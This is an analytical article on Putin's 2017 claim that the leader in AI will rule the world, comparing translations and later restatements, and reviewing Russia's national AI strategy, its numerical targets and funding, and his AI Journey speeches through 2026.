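# Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, and Russia's AI rhetoric and record since 2017

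## What Putin said to students in September 2017

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told schoolchildren at a televised lesson for the start of the school year that whoever became the leader in artificial intelligence (AI) would become the ruler of the world. The remark made headlines abroad within days. Russia had no national AI strategy until Putin approved one in October 2019, and AI has since become a regular subject of his speeches. People now use the 2017 remark either as a general statement about AI and power, with little interest in Russia itself, or as a standard for judging Russia's own record. Both uses depend on his full remarks, which included more than the famous sentence.

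### The lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the first day of school in Russia, known as the Day of Knowledge, Putin attended a careers forum for school pupils in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. According to RIA Novosti's *President of Russia* (2017), a notice from the same day, staff from the space corporation Roskosmos, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, were there to help talented pupils choose a profession. A satellite link carried a lesson from the forum to the rest of the country. The state-funded broadcaster RT reported in *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* that the lesson lasted 45 minutes and had an audience of more than a million pupils and teachers in 16,000 schools.

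AI was not the announced subject, and the Kremlin's English text of Putin's opening remarks, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), does not contain the term. The pupils had just watched videos about nuclear icebreakers, the Northern Sea Route, a new space launch centre and telemedicine, and Putin recommended space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science as fields to go into. His theme was competition. He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had much more effective technology and administration, so Russia would need "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

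Putin's remarks on AI came later in the lesson, in a conversation that also covered medicine, space and the capabilities of the human brain. He was the guest speaker at a careers day, though people sometimes quote the sentence as if it came from a military doctrine.

### The wording

Most English quotations of the passage trace back to RT's translation, in which Putin called AI "the future, not only for Russia, but for all humankind". He said it offered "colossal opportunities" but also posed threats that are hard to predict. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

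According to RT, Putin also said that he would not like to see anyone "monopolize" the field, and that if Russia became a leader in AI it would share its know-how with the whole world, "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today". The Associated Press (2017) made its own translation, which many other outlets reprinted. In that version, the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". In CNN's version, which the American site GantNews carried, Putin says that no particular "pair of hands" should achieve a monopoly. The wording differs slightly, but in all three translations Putin says that the leader will rule, opposes a monopoly and offers to share Russia's technology.

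The English word "ruler" loses some of the flavour of the Russian phrase, *vlastelin mira*. The Russian press still uses the phrase for the remark, as in the headline of RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("Putin revised his words about the 'lord of the world' in AI"). *Vlastelin* is also the word for "lord" in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*. A week after the lesson, the state news agency Sputnik translated the phrase as "the Lord of the World" in *'Hello, Vladimir Vladimirovich!': Robot Shakes Hands With Putin* (2017). The phrase sounds like something from a storybook, which is some reason not to treat its wording as precise.

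Putin's comparison with nuclear technology deserves more attention than it got. Russia shares only civilian technology in that field. Rosatom builds and fuels power reactors in other countries for payment, while Russia keeps its weapons know-how to itself. If Putin meant the comparison seriously, he was offering something like an export business whose customers would depend on Russia for a long time. That is far from a plan to keep AI for Russia alone, though also well short of giving the technology away.

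Putin also predicted that drones will fight future wars, and that once one side's drones have destroyed the other's, the loser "will have no other choice but to surrender". The fullest English version of this prediction is in AAP's *Putin* (2017), the Australian news agency's copy of the Associated Press text.

### Three claims in one sentence

People who quote the remark tend to run three claims together:

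- (a) AI will matter greatly to national power.
- (b) The leader in AI will dominate the rest.
- (c) Russia can be that leader.

Putin clearly believed claim (a), that AI matters to national power. He did not put it in those words, but he called AI the future of all humankind and said its machines would decide wars. Few people disputed the claim in 2017, and fewer would now.

Claim (b), that the leader dominates, is the famous sentence. Putin stated it without a date or conditions and gave almost no argument for it. The closest he came was the drone prediction, which describes a contest that the side with the better machines wins outright. But that prediction covers a war between two parties, and it depends on the leader in AI having better drones, and enough of them, and on the other side having no other way to keep fighting, such as nuclear weapons, which Russia has in abundance. Ruling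 the world would take several more steps, which he did not explain.

Putin did not make claim (c). He said only that if Russia became a leader, it would share, and earlier in the same lesson he had told the pupils that other countries were ahead of Russia in technology. It is fair to infer that he wanted Russia to lead, since he was probably trying to encourage the million schoolchildren he was addressing when he spoke of ruling the world. But the forecast that Russia would lead came from his readers.

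Readers also added the word "country" to Putin's claim, whose subject in the translations is "whoever" or "the one who". AIwire's *Putin* (2017), published on the day, noted that he had not specified and guessed that he meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. Most outlets did not address the ambiguity. The headline of The Verge's *Putin says the nation that leads in AI...* used "nation", and Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* said the country that masters AI would become the leader "in military might" as well. Putin probably meant a nation, since he opened the lesson by talking about sovereignty and competitors. Still, the leading developers of AI in 2017 included private companies such as Google, and "whoever" could also refer to a company.

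### How the world took it

A few weeks before Putin's remark, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had quarrelled publicly with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook over the dangers of AI. Zuckerberg had called talk of doomsday "irresponsible", according to Fox Business. Putin's remark shifted attention from what AI might do to people in general to what states might do to one another to get it first. Musk replied within days, and Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World* (2017) placed his reply directly under Putin's quotation: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3."

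Musk's reply did not dispute Putin's claim that the leader in AI will dominate. His worry is most plausible if governments believe that claim. A state that expects the winner to rule the world has a strong reason to rush, and perhaps to strike a rival who is about to win, whether or not the expectation is true. On this view, the belief causes the harm, and a head of state who broadcasts it makes matters worse. Putin's remarks about monopoly and sharing could help calm the race, but only if other governments trust his offer to share.

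Much of the press presented the remark as a move in an international race. The Verge described Putin as joining a "war of words", and AIwire wrote that "AI alarmism" had taken a geopolitical turn. *Fortune*'s *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) summarized the remark as a declaration that control of AI would be crucial to global power. That summary is fair, but Putin did not say that Russia would use AI to take over the world. He predicted that whoever leads in AI would rule the world, then said he would rather nobody held a monopoly. Quartz's *Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence* observed that Russia had little presence in mainstream AI research, which made it an unlikely leader in the field and gave another reason to doubt any such plan.

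American security analysts used the sentence mostly as evidence that governments had begun to treat AI as a matter of power. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, opens with it and credits Putin with bringing AI from the laboratories and "the basement of the Pentagon" to "the forefront of international politics". Specialists on Russia also read it as a signal to Russian officials. An analysis from the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington, dates an increase in Russian interest in AI to the period after the remark. The timing doesn't prove that the remark caused the increase, because China had published a national AI plan in July 2017 and Russian ministries had their own reasons to follow.

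The early news reports were more complete than later quotations. The Associated Press, RT, CNN and Quartz all included the passage about monopoly, and Quartz put it in its headline. The *Texas National Security Review* article opens with RT's wording and ends the quotation at "the ruler of the world", as does TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*, from July 2026. TechRadar also placed the comments "in the context of national security", although Putin made them at a school careers event.

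### The restatement of May 2019

Putin returned to the idea on 30 May 2019, at a meeting in Moscow on the development of AI. This time he was speaking to people who would have to act on it, since the government was then preparing the national strategy. In the translation published by the Russian state agency TASS in *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, he said that "if someone can have a monopoly in the field of artificial intelligence", the consequences are clear to everyone, and "they will rule the world". A second translation, in *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) from the American military affairs site Defense One, has "he will rule the world" but the same condition, a monopoly. Defense One took the sentence as Putin repeating his old belief.

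The 2019 sentence nearly repeats the 2017 one, but its condition is a monopoly, which is much harder to achieve than leadership. Every field has a leader at any given moment, even if the margin is a few months. If leadership is enough, somebody is always on the way to ruling the world, and the only safe position is first place. A monopoly means that nobody else has the technology or anything close to it, while a leader may have several competent rivals close behind. A person can therefore accept the 2019 sentence and reject the 2017 one without contradiction.

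The practical difference is large for Russia. Under the 2017 wording, it has to overtake the United States and China or submit to one of them, while under the 2019 wording it is enough that no single power has AI to itself, and a Russian system that is good but not the best would help ensure that. The rest of the 2019 speech fits this less demanding goal. Putin called for "technological sovereignty" in AI, meaning that Russia should be able to build and run the technology without depending on foreigners, and he tied this to the economy, living standards and defence. He spoke of Russia's "good starting conditions", including its schools of mathematics and physics, and wanted the country to become one of the key platforms for solving hard scientific problems, which is a more modest aim than becoming "ruler of the world".

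Putin probably meant the same thing in 2017 and 2019, though his 2017 words do not settle it. In 2017 he mentioned monopoly soon after saying that the leader in AI would rule the world, and he may have said "leader" to the schoolchildren while thinking of a leader with no rivals. The 2019 version would then be a clearer statement of a view he already held. Someone who heard only the sentence about the leader could not have guessed that he meant this.

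In 2019 he also gave a reason, which he had barely done in Yaroslavl. He argued that AI allows fast, real-time decisions based on huge amounts of information, and that this brings great advantages in quality and effectiveness. This is a sensible enough argument for claim (a), that AI matters to national power, but a weaker one for claim (b). How much better decisions help a country depends on how far behind its rivals are, which is presumably why his case for claim (b) relies so heavily on the word "monopoly".

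Three days later Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank and one of the men closest to Russia's AI effort, was asked on Russian state television about the country's prospects. TASS's *Russia may rank among top 5 leaders in Artificial Intellect sphere* (2019) quotes him as saying he "wouldn't dare say anything about the top positions". He considered reaching them an unsolvable task for the time being, but thought a place among the top five nations was realistic. He therefore publicly declined to endorse claim (c), that Russia can lead.

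Gref's opinion carried weight because he runs Sberbank (Sber), Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned and one of the country's main AI developers. Its best-known model is GigaChat, a large language model. Bendett (2019) reported in *Sneak Preview* that Putin ordered Sber in May 2019 to gather the ideas for a national AI strategy. That work preceded the October decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Sber also organises AI Journey, which the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) describes as an annual international conference on AI and machine learning in Moscow. Putin regularly speaks there, usually after touring the exhibition, which in 2025 included Sber's own humanoid robot, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. He returned to the phrase "lord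 of the world" at AI Journey in November 2026, in a speech that RBC reported as a revision of his old remark and Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reported as a repetition of it.

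## The national AI strategy of 2019 and its revisions

Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, by decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019, a little over four months after the Moscow meeting at which he repeated his claim about ruling the world. He amended it by decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024, and in November 2026 he proposed another update. His speeches leave open what being a leader in AI would involve, but the strategy gives the government goals with dates.

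### Who drafted it, and what it aims for

Sber gathered the ideas for the first version on Putin's order of May 2019. The 2019 decree does not name the bank, but it gives business a large part in the work. It calls for an association of companies and scientific organisations to help the government write the action plan and propose later amendments. *Правовое регулирование ИИ* ("Legal Regulation of AI"), a digest of Russian AI law from April 2024, lists the AI Alliance association as a coordinator of the business side. The government also made a separate agreement of intent with Sber. The bank, which develops AI itself, therefore helped decide what the state should support and stood to benefit from those decisions, though few Russian organisations knew more about the subject.

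The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the decree. The decree defines AI as a set of technologies that can "simulate human cognitive functions" and, on specific tasks, get results at least comparable to a person's. The definition covers infrastructure and data handling as well as software, so a data centre can count as AI. Taken literally, it also excludes any program that does its task worse than a person would. The strategy distinguishes this "weak" AI, which handles specialised problems, from "strong" AI, which could solve varied problems and adapt as a person does, and makes strong AI one of the aims of basic research.

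The strategy aims at "entry into the group of world leaders", which implies that Russia was not yet in the group. In the translation, Russia has the potential to become "an international leader", but the Russian original has "one of the international leaders". The document sets no target rank and lists no countries to overtake. The top-five place Gref hoped for would meet the strategy's aim, whereas the 2017 remark seems to require first place. The strategy also warns that a few leading participants are putting up barriers to dominate the world market, which is close to the worry about monopoly in Putin's 2019 restatement.

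The strategy is more ambitious about basic research than about existing AI, in which the government planned to join the leaders. It says state support for basic research must secure Russia's "leadership" in what it calls prospective techniques, which include work towards strong AI. Strong AI did not exist yet, so nobody could measure who was ahead in it.

### From goals in words to goals in numbers

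The 2019 strategy has deadlines in 2024 and 2030 but hardly any figures, because it left the target values to the government's action plan. The amended text of 2024 contains ten numerical indicators for 2030, which cover only some of the original goals.

| Area | 2019 goal for 2024 | 2019 goal for 2030 | What the 2024 indicators count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | "Significant" growth in papers, citations and practical results | No separate goal | Papers a year at top conferences and in top journals |
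| Software | Russian open-source libraries in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market | Yearly value of AI development services |
| Data | Datasets on public platforms for Russian organisations | Enough public data for all urgent AI tasks | Nothing |
| Hardware | New data centres; Russian processors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones | Russian processors in wide use at home and abroad | Total power of AI supercomputers |
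| People | Many more specialists, with high pay | No shortage of specialists; universities among the world's leaders | AI graduates a year; workers with AI skills |
| Law | The legal conditions that the strategy needs | A flexible system of regulation | Nothing |

The goals stated in words vary greatly in difficulty. Almost any growth in papers would meet the goal of a "significant" increase. The processor goal was easy to check but very hard to reach, because it required Russia to match the world's best chip designers within five years. Russia had no such processor at the end of 2024. The new indicators omit processors and measure the computing power of machines in Russia, regardless of who made the chips.

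The 2019 decree also required the strategy to be revised every three years, so the first revision was due in autumn 2022. It came about 16 months late. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, Western governments had restricted exports to Russia, and ChatGPT had prompted heads of state to discuss generative AI, which produces text and images on request.

These are six of the ten indicators, with their 2022 baselines, as the digest of Russian AI law gives them from the amended strategy:

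| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of AI to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles, cumulative |
| Total power of AI supercomputers | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflops |
| Graduates of AI degree programmes | 3,048 a year | 15,500 a year |
| Spending by organisations on adopting and using AI | 123 billion roubles a year | 850 billion roubles a year |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | 80% |
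| Public trust in AI | 55% | 80% |

The other four cover AI services (from 12 billion to 60 billion roubles a year), papers at top conferences (113 to 450 a year), papers in leading journals (103 to 450 a year) and the share of priority industries that are highly ready to adopt AI (12% to 95%).

Some of these targets are less firm than they look. The GDP target is a running total, so comparing it with the figure for 2022 alone, which gives a 56-fold increase, overstates the planned growth. If the total covers the eight years after 2022, it averages about 1.4 trillion roubles a year, or seven times the 2022 figure. The compute target, measured in exaflops (billion billion arithmetic operations a second), is roughly a fourteenfold increase. But AI chips do low-precision arithmetic many times faster than high-precision arithmetic, and the indicator as listed does not specify which kind counts.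 Raising the share of workers with AI skills from 5% to 80% would be a large increase, but it could be one of the easier targets to meet if basic chatbot use, such as drafting an email, counts as a skill.

A larger problem is that all ten indicators measure Russia against its own past. The amended strategy's goal is still a place in the group of world leaders, which depends on what other countries do. Russia could hit every target on time and still fall further behind if the leaders grow faster than the targets require Russia to grow.

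### What else changed in 2024

Putin had announced the new edition in November 2023. According to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, he put broader research on generative AI and large language models first among its aims. TASS put the amendments at around 40 pages. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a note from a legal information service, lists "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new definitions. The 2019 text had already described strong AI and made it a research goal, but large generative models were new. The amended text notes that some models of 2022 had more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and that search companies were building such models into their products within weeks of the research appearing.

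The revised strategy also mentions sanctions. According to an addition quoted by TASS, "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", together with other economic and market changes in 2022–2023, had created new challenges. The order of the strategy's tasks changed too. In 2019 support for research came first and hardware fourth, while in the 2024 list access to computing infrastructure comes first, which makes sense for a country that had lost its legal supply of the best chips.

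The strategy now uses "trust" in two senses. One of its ten indicators is public trust, measured as the share of citizens who trust AI. "Trusted" AI is an official category for technology that, roughly, meets state requirements for safety. The amended strategy makes trusted AI compulsory wherever a failure could damage Russia's security. It also plans a certification system that would be voluntary for most companies and compulsory for operators of critical information infrastructure. The 2019 text attributed low public trust partly to the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their results, which certification does not reduce, though it may reassure people.

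The 2024 text forbids delegating "responsible moral choice" to an AI system, including any decision that could affect a person's life or health. It always holds a person or an organisation legally responsible for the consequences.

The 2019 version already made it a principle that Russian organisations should use mainly Russian AI. The 2024 version adds practical steps, including Russian repositories of data and software, and standard AI tools for government agencies to share. It also includes plans for a "single space" of trusted AI in which Russia would take the leading role in international and regional cooperation. This looks like a more detailed form of Putin's 2017 offer to share AI. Foreign partners would get the technology, and Russia would largely set the standards.

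### The federal project and its money

The 2019 decree required the government to approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" by 15 December 2019, as part of a larger programme for the digital economy. The Russian government usually uses federal projects to attach money and yearly targets to a strategy, and this one has targets for each year from 2021 to 2024. *National strategy*, a page prepared for Russia's national AI portal, puts the project's funding at 24.1 billion roubles from the state budget and 5.1 billion from other sources.

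Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI* (2023) reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced 5.2 billion roubles of federal money for AI for 2024 alone, a little over 50 million US dollars at the time. These sums are plans and do not show how much the ministries spent.

Even the planned sums are small beside the strategy's targets. Organisations in Russia spent 123 billion roubles on adopting and using AI in 2022, more than twenty times the federal allocation for 2024, and the government wants them to spend 850 billion in 2030. Most of the money for AI therefore has to come from companies, and Sber, which the state controls, is an obvious candidate. So the federal allocation alone understates what the state can direct towards AI, but it is still too small to suggest that the government expects the leader in AI to rule the world.

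Outside observers noticed the shortage early. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2022), an overview of Russian AI policy documents up to December 2022, includes a think tank's "rather pessimistic evaluation" of Russian AI, which recommends vastly increasing funding.

The 2024 decree moved the work into a new national project on the "data economy", which runs to 2030. The deadline for including AI in the project was 1 July 2024, according to *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024). Slides from March 2024 by Gleb Shuklin of Russia's Big Data Association show AI as one part of the planned project, alongside quantum technology, cybersecurity, cloud computing and several other fields. In August 2024, the prime minister transferred responsibility for AI to the Ministry of Digital Development, DataGuidance reported.

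*AI Regulation in Russia*, an August 2025 note by the consultancy Kesarev, says that the new federal AI project and its indicators follow a "catch-up development" model and are also meant to offset sanctions, the fall in venture investment and the emigration of skilled people. Kesarev adds that Russia does not currently present itself as a global front-runner in AI. This is hard to reconcile with the strategy's talk of leading positions in the world, but it probably better describes how officials set their targets.

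### Targets met, and how much that proves

The official results are good, at least for research papers. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education reported that publications on AI exceeded their targets in 2023 (*В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*) and again in 2024 (*В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*). For 2024 it counted 165 AI papers by Russian specialists in leading journals and 111 at top conferences, against a target of 90 for each. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78 (78 papers with at least 78 citations each), against a target of 56.

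But Russia had passed these targets before 2024 began. The ministry's own figures for 2023 show 137 journal papers in Scopus, one of the two databases it uses, and an h-index of at least 76. An h-index covers all past papers and practically never falls, so Russia was practically certain to meet the 2024 target of 56. The amended strategy also gives a 2022 baseline of 113 top-conference papers, already well above the 90 planned for 2024.

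Russia had 113 papers in 2022 and 111 in 2024, which is much less encouraging than the ministry's headline. If both figures count the same conferences, Russia's output there did not grow in those two years and must roughly quadruple to reach the target of 450 by 2030. The government would then have beaten its yearly plan without getting any closer to that target. The two counts may differ in method, however, so they are grounds for doubt but don't prove failure.

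The ministry was also reporting on a programme in its own field, so its report was not an independent audit. On training, slides by Anastasia Saprykina, an official who works on the National Technology Initiative, list 122 AI programmes and 4,148 retrained teachers by June 2024. These figures do not show how many good specialists the training produced.

The government had to start measuring several other indicators almost from scratch. The Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko had announced a survey of organisations and government bodies, starting on 19 August 2024, to calculate the strategy's indicators. Putin had approved the targets six months earlier, so the 2022 baselines must have come from other data, and later progress may partly reflect the change of method.

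### The proposed update to 2036

On 26 November 2026, at AI Journey, Putin proposed updating the strategy again, "designed to run to 2036", and approving a national action plan (Anton Balakirev, 2026, *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* ["Putin proposed updating Russia's AI strategy, designed to run to 2036"], on the site of the state news channel Vesti). He argued that a country that wants to lead in AI must both create advanced systems and get people and autonomous systems to work together as harmoniously as possible. Russia would have to reorganise its management, production, economy and social services to do this, he said.

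His wording is odd, because the strategy he approved in 2019 and amended in 2024 runs to 2030. He probably meant that the updated version would run to 2036, which is how the newspaper *Izvestia* summarised it. The business daily *Kommersant* also reported the proposal.

In the words Balakirev quotes, Putin does not say who should prepare the update or by when. The 2019 decree's rules on revision, if they still apply, suggest that the government and the AI Alliance will draft the next version and that it is due by February 2027.

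Almost everything else about the content is open. Putin's emphasis on people working with autonomous systems suggests that the new version will put more weight on using AI across the economy than on building the best models. In the quoted passage, he gave no new figures for compute, graduates or money and did not mention the ten targets for 2030. The government could keep those targets and add harder ones for 2036, or postpone the same targets by six years.

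## Putin's speeches at the AI Journey conferences

Putin spoke at AI Journey every year from 2019 to 2026, which makes it easy to follow changes in his views. The host company sells AI, so some praise for Russian products is to be expected. In 2019 he wanted Russia to be among the world's leaders in AI. By 2025 he was talking mainly about not depending on foreign models, and in November 2026 he returned to the "lord of the world" claim.

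| Year | Aim for Russia | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | To be one of the global leaders in AI | A weaker place in the world |
| 2020 | To invest in AI in time | Sleeping through a technological breakthrough |
| 2021 | Research towards strong AI, and cooperation with other countries | Outside interference and open access to personal data |
| 2022 | Mass adoption within the decade, using original technology | Copying foreign solutions |
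| 2023 | Stronger Russian generative AI | A Western monopoly and Western bias in models |
| 2024 | World leadership in creating AI and in the scale of its use | Models built on other countries' values |
| 2025 | Russia's own language models | Critical dependence on foreign systems |
| 2026 | Wide adoption, with people and autonomous systems working together | Foreign control over AI that Russia relies on |

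### From leadership to adoption, 2019–2022

On 9 November 2019, a month after he approved the national strategy, Putin told the conference that Russia should and could become "one of the global leaders" in AI. According to TASS, he called this a question of Russia's place in the world and said that the country's defence depended on it. The aim matches the strategy's and falls well short of ruling the world. He based his confidence on Russian education in mathematics and physics. His main demand was for far more programmers, mathematicians, computer linguists and data specialists, and better training for them, TASS reported.

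Putin gave the 2020 speech online on 4 December. According to TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype*, he said that AI was not hype and would not "fade away", and that history had swept away corporations and even countries that "slept through" a technological breakthrough. This was roughly the reverse of his 2017 claim, because it warned that those who fell behind would disappear instead of saying that the leader would rule. The later version is easier to accept, since only one country can come first but many can avoid coming last.

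In the same discussion he compared AI with nuclear energy, as he had in 2017, but this time to make a point about risk. According to a transcript extract on consult-cct.ru, he said that the danger depends on how carefully people use the technology, including in the military. A virtual assistant called Afina then asked him whether an AI could become president. Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020) quotes him as replying, "I hope not. At any rate, not yet." His reason was that AI has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience.

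Putin's speech in November 2021, a little over three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, was the most international in tone. According to a summary of the Kremlin's transcript by CNA (2021), an American research organisation, he called for countries to cooperate because the uses of AI, from protecting the planet to studying outer space, were "truly civilizational challenges". He wanted research that combined the natural sciences with the humanities, which he considered indispensable for strong AI. The summary also mentions external interference and open access to personal data.

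By the next conference, in November 2022, Western governments had restricted exports to Russia. Putin said Russia should study the best foreign work but "not mindlessly duplicate" it, according to TASS's *Putin urges not to copy foreign IT solutions*. He also wanted every Russian industry to adopt AI on a mass scale within the decade, and adoption remained a theme of his later speeches. It is a less competitive aim than leadership, since a country can put AI into its hospitals and factories without having the world's best models.

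### Western models and Russian values, 2023

The conference of 24 November 2023 was the first since the release of ChatGPT, and Putin spent much of his speech on the values in language models. According to Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023), he called the dominant Western programs "xenophobic", accused them of "cancelling" Russian culture and asked for models rooted in Russia's own traditional culture. He said, according to the Associated Press, that many systems learn from Western data and serve the Western market, so they reflect the part of Western ethics and public policy "to which we object".

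Putin was partly right, because a language model's answers depend on which text its developers chose to train it on and how they trained it afterwards. But he treated a skewed selection of data as if it were a deliberate attempt to cancel a culture. A model trained to suit the Russian state would also be slanted.

Putin also began using the word "monopoly" in a narrower sense. In 2017 and 2019 he had meant a worldwide monopoly over AI, without specifying who might hold it. Now he meant Western firms dominating the Russian market. TASS's *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous'* quotes him calling this "unacceptable, dangerous and impermissible".

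He was more positive about Russia's own products, saying that Russia was one of the few countries with its own generative AI and large language models and needed to strengthen that advantage. According to TASS, he named GigaChat, Sber's image generator Kandinsky and two systems from the internet company Yandex. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) noted that the United States and China were leading the field. Putin's main announcement was the new edition of the national strategy. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly* described the speech as both "a statement of intent" and a critique of Western dominance.

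### Worldview sovereignty and the BRICS countries, 2024

On 11 December 2024 Putin took the complaint about values further, calling Russia's own AI research a condition of its "worldview sovereignty", according to the Kremlin's transcript. He argued that people still set the principles on which AI works, and that their values, language, history and national interests guide them. He concluded that Russia had to create such technology itself, together with "those who are willing to work". He wanted the developers to draw on Russian philosophers and religious thinkers as well as mathematicians.

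Putin returned to leadership in the same speech, saying that Russia "must become a world leader" both in creating AI and in the scale of its use. On strong AI, which he described as technology that will surpass humans in key activities, he asked only that Russians be "equal participants in the global race". This more modest phrase fits well with his 2019 wording about monopoly.

Nearly all his examples were about using AI. A Sber model was sorting the millions of appeals that citizens send to his annual phone-in, and he asked the government to help the regions offer services through generative AI. He also said that burglaries in Moscow had fallen almost 35 times "precisely because of" AI. He did not separate the effect of AI from other causes such as ordinary cameras and policing, and a fall of that size surely had more than one cause.

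The international part of the speech concerned an alliance of national AI associations from BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and from other interested states. Gref told the audience that researchers from 15 countries were joining. Putin promised the "Global South and East" advice, technical help and models in their own languages. In 2021 he had called for cooperation among countries in general, but now he focused mainly on Asia, Africa and Latin America.

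Aakash Guglani, an Indian technology policy specialist, argued that a narrow group of technology companies should not decide children's future, and Putin agreed that the work of bringing AI into schools "should not be delegated to large corporations". This was a little awkward for the hosts, because Gref had just said that Sber and its partners were trying to export their educational products.

### Sovereign models, 2025

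By November 2025 Putin was speaking mainly about Russia's own models. He called owning generative AI a matter of national sovereignty, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. He argued that such models produce huge amounts of new information and so can shape how people see the world and eventually "the semantic space of entire countries". HSE reported that he had earlier called for "sovereign AI" at the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum on international affairs. The term means AI that a country builds, trains and runs under its own control, so that no foreign party can switch it off or set its values.

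In 2023 Putin's complaint was that Western models treated Russia badly. His argument was broader in 2025, when he ruled out "critical dependence on foreign systems", which, taken literally, includes those of friendly countries such as China. TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries* reports that he also described "entire leading countries" competing to have their own foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Several countries can succeed in such a contest at once, because each is seeking a model of its own.

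Putin's main instruction was to create a single body to coordinate work on Russian models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). According to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a note from a law firm, he gave the job to the government and his own administration, along with a plan for adopting AI across the country. The government already had an analytical centre for AI, but it lacked the administrative weight to manage the industry, so Russia still had no body able to run its AI strategy six years after the first one. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Putin also proposed nuclear energy as the way to expand Russia's computing power for AI.

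He also warned against overusing AI, for instance in education. The next day his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters that Putin does not use AI in his own work (TASS, *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*).

### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin came to the 2026 conference with Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, after Kremlin talks that had run past midnight, according to *Kommersant*'s *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026) ("Putin spoke at the plenary session of AI Journey in Moscow"). The two men spent an hour and a half in the exhibition and watched humanoid robots perform a ballet, Andrei Kolesnikov wrote in *Kommersant*.

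Two Russian outlets then gave nearly opposite accounts of what he said about ruling the world. RBC reported that he had revised the claim. In its summary, he used to say that a monopoly in AI would make its holder "lord of the world", and now said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, because people and autonomous systems also have to work together. Infox.ru reported that he had repeated it. In that version he warned that the countries leading in AI would become lords of the world and added, "I spoke about this 10 years ago." (It was nine.)

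Without a transcript of the speech, the two accounts can be reconciled only by inference, but they fit together fairly well. On this point, Infox.ru directly quotes only the reminder about ten years ago, which could introduce a correction as easily as a repetition. Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026), a Turkish report from the next day, supports RBC's account, with Putin saying that owning AI does not guarantee ruling the world. His argument for updating the strategy on the day of the speech, that a leader needs more than advanced systems, is also consistent with RBC's account.

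So he most likely recalled the old sentence and added a condition. He still believes that AI determines who is powerful and that leading in it is worth a great effort, but he no longer believes that having the best models is enough. He may even have kept the 2017 sentence whole and changed the meaning of "leader" from the country with the best AI to the country that also uses it best. In that case, both headlines are defensible.

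Putin's new position contradicts his record less than RBC's headline suggests. RBC compared it with his 2019 claim that whoever has a monopoly in AI will rule the world, but a country can have the newest models without having a monopoly. The new position does conflict with his 2017 claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, at least if the leader is whoever has the best models.

### His other points that day

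Putin's most concrete fear was a shutdown from abroad. According to Infox.ru, Putin said Russia must not end up in a position where somebody in another country can press a button "and everything stops working", and that nobody must ever be able to use AI against Russia. This is a reasonable worry for a country under sanctions, because a foreign company that supplies a model over the internet can end the service at any time. Running a model on Russian computers removes that risk, but Russia would still need replacement chips.

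He also returned to values, saying that a model trained on foreign values will "recode" the people who merely consume it, according to another Infox.ru report. RT reported that he wanted Russia itself to control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. This goes further than the 2023 complaint because he was demanding supervision of Russian developers as well as protection from foreign ones.

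The headlines about AI's potential for harm were stronger than the speech. RIA Novosti's headline said Putin had warned that AI could become a still more powerful weapon (*oruzhie*) in human hands. The agency's summary instead uses the word "tool" (*orudie*), one letter different in Russian, and says the tool serves both creation and harm, including in the military sphere. Putin called for protection of critical infrastructure against incidents involving AI, according to the business daily *Vedomosti*, and for strong measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Haberler. RT's headline similarly said Russia was continuing to bet on "sovereign" models, while the words RT quotes are "modern and foundation models".

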